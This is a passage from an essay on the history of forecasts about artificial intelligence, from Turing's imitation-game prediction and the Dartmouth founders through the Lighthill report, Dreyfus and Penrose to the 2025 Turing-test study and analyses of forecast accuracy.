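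Jefferson's condition concerns feeling, so a machine could not meet it just by producing a good sonnet. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. We find out whether a pupil understands a poem by questioning him, and Turing thought we should treat a machine the same way. His reply shows that nobody can check Jefferson's condition from outside, but not that a machine with good answers feels anything. The disagreement is therefore about what thinking is, and later events can't decide it.

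### Wiener and von Neumann

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, was more concerned with how machines would affect employment than with whether they would think. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he argued that machines would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions, as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He estimated that the new tools would take roughly ten to twenty years to come into wide use, barring another great war.

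The mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not happen within his twenty years. Unemployment in the United States averaged below 7 per cent in every year from 1950 to 1970, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. Wiener was right that machines would take over routine decisions, but he underestimated the new work that people would find. He was more cautious about chess. He correctly thought someone could build a machine that played as well as most people, but he set no date for it.

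John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who led the construction of a computer at Princeton, compared electronic parts to nerve cells in his influential 1945 design for an earlier computer, the EDVAC. But in a letter to Wiener in November 1946, he complained that by starting with the human brain they had picked the most complicated object under the sun. He thought they would do better to begin with something as simple as a virus.

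The physicist E. T. Jaynes recalled von Neumann's answer to a sceptic at a talk in 1948: if the man would say precisely what a machine could not do, von Neumann could always build one that did it. This promise holds only for tasks that somebody can describe precisely, and some tasks that are easy for people, such as recognising a face, are very hard to describe. Von Neumann saw this difficulty himself. In a lecture the same year, he suggested that the simplest complete description of how we see likenesses might be the brain's own wiring.

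He also tried to estimate how much the brain stores, in lectures he was preparing when he fell ill in 1955. He took ten billion nerve cells, each receiving 14 binary digits a second for sixty years, or about two billion seconds, and assumed that the brain forgets nothing:

10¹⁰ × 14 × (2 × 10⁹) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ binary digits

Turing had put the brain's storage capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits, and favoured the lower end. Von Neumann's figure is 280,000 times the top of that range. Two of the world's best-informed people therefore had no common basis for estimating how large a thinking machine would have to be.

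The table classifies the claims made by everyone except Turing.

| Speaker | Claim | Kind of claim | Knowledge of the machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage, 1837 | Engines will serve capitals and universities | Usefulness | Designed them | Right, over a century later |
| Airy, 1842 | The Difference Engine is worthless | Usefulness | Directed large calculations by hand | Right for making tables |
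| Lovelace, 1843 | The Analytical Engine originates nothing | Principle | Studied the design with Babbage | Depends on the meaning of "originate" |
| Hartree, 1946 and 1949 | Present machines do not think, and later ones might | Principle | Built and used them | Right about the machines of his day |
| Hartree, about 1950 | Three computers are enough for Britain | Usefulness | Built and used them | Wrong, if Bowden remembered correctly |
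| Jefferson, 1949 | A machine equals a brain only if it feels | Principle | Knew brains, not computers | No agreed test |
| Von Neumann, 1948 | A machine can do any task someone can state precisely | Principle | Designed and built them | Not refuted, but second-hand |
| Wiener, 1950 | Mass unemployment as automation spreads over ten to twenty years | Timing and social effect | Designed wartime control devices | Wrong on the date |
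| Fermi, 1954 | Demand will outgrow one computer | Usefulness | Used them | Right |

Fermi and Hartree both worked with computers but reached opposite conclusions about demand for them, so that experience did not guarantee a good forecast. Most of the claims about machine intelligence concerned what was possible in principle and gave no date, so nobody can give them a Brier score or check their calibration.

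### Turing's fifty years

Turing gave a date for his prediction. He had designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory and was writing programs for the one at Manchester when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

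In 1950, Alan Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. The machine would then fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would do so half the time, because the interrogator would be guessing.

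The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing was counting on a 6,000-fold increase in memory, which takes between twelve and thirteen doublings, or one every four years. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working almost every day for fifty years would fill the larger memory, if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, and proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments.

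Turing may also have chosen an encouraging date to persuade philosophers to take computers seriously. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. But Turing repeated the forecast the next year in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), so he probably believed it.

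Turing's forecast about memory was correct. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly what an ordinary new personal computer had in 2000, and the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had more than ten times as much. He expected engineering to keep pace and programming to be the main difficulty, but he underestimated how long the programming would take. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on his game, reserved its grand prize for a program that robustly passed. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), nobody had won it when the contest ended in 2020.

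Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but in 2000 others would certainly still have disagreed with them.

### The controlled test of 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the closest version so far of the game Turing described. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from Prolific, an online service. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

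They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. These are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. For comparison, they added ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some versions had a "persona", an instruction to write like an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang and gives very short answers.

| System | Judged human by students | Judged human on Prolific | Judged human overall | Interrogators right overall |
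|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

Turing's limit for the last column was 70 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona was well below it, and interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama were within the limit overall, though not among the students. On this evidence, Turing's forecast came true about 75 years after he made it, roughly 25 years later than he expected.

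A looser version of the test gives a slightly earlier date. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* describes a large online game in which each player talked to one partner and judged whether it was a person. Players who talked to a program identified it correctly only 60 per cent of the time. This result is harder to compare with Turing's figure, because the players had no human to judge the program against. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators had identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time in tests with both a human and a machine.

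Turing's 30 per cent threshold is undemanding. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, nearly met it, passing as human in 23 per cent of games and in 27 per cent of those with Prolific participants. Some interrogators judged it human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. With careless enough judges, a very simple program could have met the threshold decades ago. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is a much stronger result, because the same judges could usually tell that ELIZA was a machine.

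It is less clear what the program's success shows. Turing imagined an interrogator who asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but the interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the games and made small talk in 61 per cent. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks alone cannot explain the program's success, because it had to seem more human than an actual person each time. This is not fully convincing. If interrogators judge mainly by style, a program that uses well-chosen slang can beat a person who writes stiffly. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence is only part of that.

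Turing thought a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes to pass as human, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. In his specimen conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. This anticipated a finding from 2025, when interrogators who picked a witness as human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were right more often than most. The models' persona instructions included not claiming wide knowledge of the world.

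Turing was wrong, or at least unsupported, about how much memory the game would need. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at the usual 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or about 6,500 times his figure. A smaller program might pass, but none of the systems that passed was close to as small as he expected. He was more accurate about educating a machine, since GPT-4.5 and Llama learned from text and from feedback on their answers.

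### "At least a hundred years"

Turing gave a very different estimate in January 1952, in a BBC discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence. In this version of the test, a machine had to deceive a considerable proportion of a jury who were not experts on machines. Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance if no questions were barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years.

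Turing's two estimates do not strictly conflict. In 1950 he asked for a 30 per cent success rate after five minutes of questioning, and in 1952 he was probably imagining a longer and more searching examination. The later forecast is harder to score because he did not specify how long the questioning would last or what he meant by a "considerable" proportion of the jury.

Taken literally, Turing's 1952 prediction has already failed. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were lay people who could ask anything, including trick questions designed to expose a language model, and they were wrong in nearly three quarters of their verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona. This happened 27 years before the earliest date Turing allowed. On this reading, he was too pessimistic in 1952, after being too optimistic about much the same test in 1950.

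On a stricter reading, the 1952 forecast is still unresolved. A model that can pass as a taciturn teenager for five minutes might be detected if a questioner like Newman had an hour with it. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer conversations, expert interrogators or a reward for correct answers might make the machines easier to detect, and their experiment included none of these.

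## How did forecasts of AI from 1956 to 2015 turn out?

Turing predicted that machines would pass a short version of his test within fifty years, but would need at least a hundred to pass what was probably a harder one. The researchers who founded artificial intelligence around the time of the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 predicted greater achievements by earlier dates, nearly all of which have passed.

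### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had both been at Dartmouth, and with the programmer Cliff Shaw they had written a program that found proofs in logic. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), with a note that the two men had produced its content jointly. Simon told his audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that within ten years:

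1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

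Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes much of the talk, but cuts the psychology prediction off after "qualitative statements". The shortened prediction could hardly have failed, since many theories in psychology were already qualitative statements.

Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. One learned to tell two written characters apart, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer in Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. Some relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer. He warned that successful examples were still very few.

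IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Simon had forecast that a computer would do this within ten years, but it took thirty-nine and a half. Some people recognized at the time that ten years was too short. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page quotes someone who had read about Newell, Simon and Shaw's chess program and recalls laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess", though he misdates the talk to 1956.

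It is harder to say when the mathematical prediction came true. Colton concluded in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* (2002) that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians considered important. Programs had done one or the other. A theorem prover had solved the Robbins problem, a long-standing question in algebra, but people had posed it and done much of the preparation. Another program, Graffiti, proposed interesting conjectures and left mathematicians to prove them. AI systems have since proved new results in research mathematics, so Colton's conclusion is out of date. Mathematicians can still argue about whether a program discovers a theorem when a person has chosen the problem, but any theorem that might qualify was proved decades after 1967.

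Whether the prediction about music came true depends on which critics one asks. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and mistook the one by David Cope's composing program for real Bach. The listeners were not critics, and the program worked by recombining patterns from Bach's own music. If the result counts, the prediction came true thirty years late. In psychology, computer models became influential, but most theories never took that form.

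In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied, in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons. But he had predicted when computers would do these things, and none of the four predictions came true by the date he gave. His assessment would be defensible if he had predicted only what computers would eventually do.

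### Machines as capable as people

Simon's most quoted forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at driving a digger, it pays to have the machine keep the books and the person drive. Simon's technological claim was false in 1980,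 and machines still could not do every kind of human work in 2026. His list of the jobs people would keep has proved more accurate. It included driving earth-moving equipment and handling things in rough surroundings, and physical work in untidy places is still among the hardest to automate.

Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, went further and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. People would have it design a still better machine, leading to an explosion of progress. The table lists both men's forecasts in order, from the originals that Muehlhauser quotes.

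| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science, at a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion | 1978 |
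| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI substantially solved within a generation | About 1992 to 1997 |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, around 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

None of these predictions came true on time. On a generous reading, Minsky's had come true by 2026, about thirty years late, since few intellectual subjects were still wholly beyond machines. There was still no general agreement that any machine met Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

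Good was less wrong than Minsky. If "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, Good's 1965 forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. Minsky wrote that he was "convinced", and if that meant 95 per cent, his forecast has a score of 0.90. Good also made his 1959 date conditional on somebody building the machine within a hundred years, which he thought likely but not certain, and he pushed his date back by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970.

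The most extravagant forecast from this period is probably not genuine. In *Life* magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon alone for months. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could find no source from before 1981 for Minsky holding that view, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in 1970.

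### How many researchers agreed?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and looked up the original forecasts. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early papers in the field gave no date for human-level AI. Sceptical researchers may have had less reason to publish one.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also at Dartmouth. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer whose individual components had no easily described function. Designing one would need "very penetrating insights". Two years later he wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. Both remarks fit what happened, since large artificial neural networks transformed pattern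 recognition and translation in the 2010s, although they ran on conventional digital chips.

At the same 1961 discussion, Minsky said that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky also said the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who said he was no expert on computers, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was almost completely false, but did not change Pierce's mind.

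A survey shows typical opinion better than remarks from a panel do. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group, at Edinburgh, asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. All of them worked in or close to machine intelligence.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
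| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. More than half the respondents expected human-level machines by 2022 and were too early. But the most popular of the three answers was the longest, and events have not contradicted it. Polling the whole field in 1972 would have produced a much more cautious forecast than asking Minsky or Good. Michie did not ask respondents how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

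### Why the founders were too hasty

Simon, Minsky and Good knew AI at first hand, but they expected too much too soon. Knowledgeable people in the best-known stories about flight and fission made the opposite mistake of expecting too little.

The difference may come from recent experience, since each man seems to have judged how much work remained by how well recent work had gone. Wilbur Wright gave his fifty-year estimate after a bad season with his glider, and Fermi gave his estimate of ten per cent before anyone had measured the neutrons. Simon made his forecast after two years in which nearly everything he and Newell tried had worked on a small scale. This is a guess from three cases, but McCarthy's account of his own field supports part of it. He wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that people occasionally devised a general scheme that seemed able to solve any problem once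 it had the relevant knowledge, and gave Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver as an example. If the scheme had been as general as its inventors believed, their dates might have been right. McCarthy asked future inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

Many early researchers also expected a program that mastered chess to be close to mastering everything, because they thought chess contained the essence of intelligence. Deep Blue mastered chess but could do nothing else.

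Selection bias explains part of the contrast between the stories about flight and those about AI. People retell doubts about aeroplanes because aeroplanes arrived, and they retell promises about thinking machines because the machines failed to arrive for so long. Michie's survey does not have this problem, and its forecasts also tended to be too early.

### Lighthill's survey

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for most British university science, asked Sir James Lighthill to review AI. He held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluid dynamics. The council wanted an outsider, and he knew little about AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and called the result a "highly personal view". The council published it in *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, with replies from four other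 scientists.

Lighthill may not have been fully independent. The council was worried about costs, and Michie's department wanted an expensive American computer. The historian Jon Agar re-examined the report's origins in *What is science for?* (2020). According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), his work shows that the council gave Lighthill strong guidance about what it expected him to find.

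Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** Machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating, or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system.** Computer models that psychologists and biologists can test against data from people and animals.
- **B, building robots.** A "bridge" between the other two. It included robots with hands and cameras, and also programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

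Lighthill thought that advanced automation (category A) and computer-based study of the central nervous system (category C) had made respectable but disappointing progress. He thought both should continue, in closer contact with engineering and biology. He thought that robot building (category B), which was meant to connect the two, had failed, and that without it AI was not really one subject.

His general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks *n* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, has to consider about 35ⁿ lines of play:

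- 4 moves ahead gives about 1.5 million lines.
- 6 moves ahead gives about 1.8 billion.
- 8 moves ahead gives about 2.3 trillion.

A computer a thousand times as fast can look less than two moves further ahead. Lighthill argued that extra speed helps just as little whenever a program has to combine items from a large store of knowledge, so faster computers would not make general methods work. The successful programs worked because people had given them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

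### The replies, and what happened next

McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. In chess, for example, a program can skip a line of play as soon as it has found a better one elsewhere, a method called alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed among the field's achievements. At best it reduces the 2.3 trillion lines to about 3 million and roughly doubles how far ahead a given computer can look. Lighthill was right that the number of lines still explodes, but a program can look much further ahead before that happens than his argument suggests.

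McCarthy's larger complaint was that the three categories left out the main scientific purpose of AI, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a brain or a machine. Michie made the same point by comparing robots to wind tunnels, since both were test equipment. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of birds is aerodynamics, he argued, not the building of wind tunnels. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions. Michie had his own department to defend, but this objection was reasonable because the United States was doing at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain.

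Lighthill also made forecasts, but none beyond the end of the century. He reported a general view that nobody would build a general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000. Scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, or machines more intelligent than people by 2000. No such machine existed by 2000, so Lighthill was right. He was also right that specialised programs built on human knowledge would do well. By 1986 one of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders.

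His predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He said that reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on handwritten cheques, and shops sold dictation software. He also found the results in chess discouraging, but Deep Blue won within twenty-five years of his report. It worked much as he had described, searching very fast and judging positions by rules supplied by people.

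McCarthy had also bet £250 that a program would play much better chess by 1978. He lost the bet, after writing that he would be disappointed but "not extremely surprised" to lose.

The report damaged AI in Britain. An overview published with the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, until the government's Alvey programme restored funding in the 1980s. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the government ended support at all but two universities. Lighthill had predicted that category B would lose prestige and then funding, and his report helped make this happen.

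Its effect elsewhere is less certain. Agar notes in *What is science for?* that people have considered the report a major cause of the slowdown in AI research. In the United States, however, Congress had told the military to pay for research with a clear military use, which reduced funding for basic AI research independently of Lighthill. The American researcher Nils Nilsson even dates the field's "boomtimes" from 1975. The chairman of an American society of AI researchers, writing in its newsletter, SIGART (1973), called such criticism an excellent opportunity to evaluate what the field had achieved, "though perhaps for the wrong reasons".

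### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972.

Dreyfus's best argument was about relevance. The programs of the time followed explicit rules, and a program can't apply a rule without a way to pick out which facts about the situation matter. If it uses another rule for that, it needs a further rule to apply that one, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they grasp a situation as a whole before they reason about it. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given an example of the problem in 1960, when he asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. A programmer could add that fact, but there would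 always be other sentences that depended on facts the program lacked. Dreyfus concluded that early successes on small, tidy problems were little evidence of progress towards general intelligence, and that the field would soon stall.

Progress in AI did stall, for about the reason Dreyfus gave. After reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser judged its criticisms largely correct, though he had expected it to be poor because Dreyfus came from a school of philosophy with no obvious connection to computing. He adds that AI researchers hardly answered the criticisms, and often misrepresented them when they did, but admits that he can't know how he would have reacted without hindsight.

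Dreyfus was less reliable about chess. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even at amateur level. Two years later MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that computers could not improve. That is a fair reading of his sentence, but he had also argued that good players depend on a kind of insight that counting out moves cannot replace, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion largely by counting out moves.

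Whether Dreyfus's main prediction failed depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when the context shows he meant one programmed with explicit rules. The language models of the 2020s run on digital computers and can handle the box and the pen example, so the broad claim is false. The narrow claim has held up well, because these models learned from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Dreyfus was cautious about learning machines too. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart suggested that a neural network might have to share the human brain's size, structure and initial connections to generalise as people do. Language models don't closely match the brain in any of these ways, but they still generalise well across many subjects.

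### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a claim of principle in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that human understanding involves something no computer can even simulate. His argument rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take a set of axioms and rules, *F*, that a computer could apply. If *F* is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement, *G*(*F*), that nobody can prove within *F*. Penrose then reasons as follows:

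1. Suppose *F* captures every method by which mathematicians establish truths.
2. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they accept that *F* proves only truths.
3. They can therefore see that *G*(*F*) is true.
4. *F* cannot prove *G*(*F*), so *F* did not capture all their methods after all.

The second step is the weak point, because a mathematician's brain might carry out a computation too complicated for anyone to write down or check for soundness. The librarian Mortimer Taube used Gödel's theorem to argue against AI in 1961. Muehlhauser answers that if brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, machines should be able to as well.

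Penrose replied in 1994 that even if mathematicians could not verify *F*, they could reason that if they were *F*, then *F* would have to be sound, because they are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that any system that reasons about its own soundness and is certain of it runs into a contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. The contradiction that Penrose found may therefore show only that mathematicians cannot be certain of their own soundness.

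The argument yields few forecasts that anyone can check. It does not imply that any particular theorem can be proved by people but never by computers, since for any given *G*(*F*) a programmer can write a stronger program that proves it. Penrose did expect that a sufficiently thorough test would always expose a computer's lack of understanding. In *Shadows of the Mind* he described a chess position in which Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, was certain of a draw if it kept its wall of pawns closed. It captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall, and lost. This showed that a program could play very well and still miss something a beginner would see, and language models have since made comparable mistakes. But computers have also found new proofs in research mathematics, and this is evidence against Penrose's view because he thought mathematical insight was the ability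 most clearly beyond them. The evidence does not refute his view, since he gave no date and set no particular test.

### Collecting the forecasts

After 1973 researchers became more careful. According to Muehlhauser, the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling specialised programs like R1. At a conference panel in 1984, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter", a term that remained in use. One search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power.

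Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of AI, carried out that search. The resulting collection held 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed it in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They reduced each dated prediction to a single year and measured how far ahead it lay. More than a third fell between fifteen and twenty-five years after the prediction was made. They found no sign of the tendency, suspected by some writers, to predict human-level AI just before one's own expected death. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

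The comparison with non-experts, which many writers repeated, was based on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on some other kind of reasoning, and they agreed that this was an error. AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection and found that people working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, or optimists may have chosen to work on general AI.

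The 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection that Muehlhauser examined come from a narrow range of people. Five are by the earliest AI scientists, eighteen are by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and twenty-three come from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser counts twenty-nine others, but only nineteen of the 65 remain. A search that started from a different social circle might have found quite different forecasts.

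The collection is also too recent to show much about accuracy. A twenty-year forecast from one of Kruel's interviews falls due in 2031 or 2032. Some older forecasts can't be fully judged yet either. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That date has passed, but he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. People who say that forecasters have always put human-level AI twenty years away, and have always been wrong, rely mainly on the handful of forecasts from before 1971.

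Some later forecasts erred in the other direction, by expecting progress to be too slow. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the distinguished astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. Hut was a keen Go player but not a specialist in AI. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years, and said he did not like making predictions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

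## Do experts forecast technology better than others?

Coulom, a specialist, misjudged the date of AlphaGo's victory by about eight years, and Hut, an outsider, by more than eighty, but Hut made his forecast much earlier. Each expected the wait to be at least five times as long as it was. So even two forecasts of the same event can't show whether specialists do better, and most famous predictions are single remarks that somebody thought worth repeating, with no second forecast to compare them with.

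### What a book of blunders can show

If experts make 1,000 forecasts, are 95 per cent confident of each, and are perfectly calibrated, about fifty will still be wrong. A book that collected only those fifty would contain real mistakes by confident, distinguished people, but a reader who never heard of the other 950 would conclude that experts are bad at forecasting.

Suppose a second group makes 1,000 forecasts with the same confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time. A collector with room for fifty of its 300 failures prints the funniest, and the two books look much the same. Such a book is about equally likely to appear whether experts are well calibrated or badly overconfident, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and reading the book should hardly change anybody's opinion of experts.

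To judge experts, a reader needs a base rate, the share of all forecasts of a given kind that come true. *The Experts Speak*, the collection in which Cerf and Navasky repeated the false Duell quotation, cannot provide one because they did not count the correct forecasts. They also did not compare the experts with anyone else, so the book cannot show whether laymen would have done better or worse.

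Some compilers draw general lessons from such lists anyway. Quartz introduces its list of failed predictions by claiming that expert error has "a specific structure". It says experts tend to be right about the direction of change and wrong about its pace, main uses and social consequences. That may be true, but the list is poor evidence for it, since the compiler picked only failures and picked them partly because they illustrated these patterns.

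### Studies that chose by a rule

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

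Wise also found that people who predicted no change were right about as often as people who predicted change. His sample covers the same period as the popular stories about flight and atomic energy, but in those stories the doubters are always wrong.

*Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, breaks the results down into 18 areas of technology. Housing did worst, with 4 of 22 forecasts right (18 per cent), and new materials did best, with 14 of 18 (78 per cent). The median area was at 45 per cent, and half the areas lay between 38 and 51. With only about twenty forecasts in an area, luck can easily move the percentage by twenty points, so the highest and lowest figures are imprecise, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them.

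The textbook calls this record "much better than chance", but it is unclear what chance would be. A coin toss gives the right answer half the time only when there are two equally likely answers. For forecasts, the success rate depends on what is predicted, since detailed predictions made at random would almost all be wrong, while obvious ones, such as that houses would still have roofs, would all be right.

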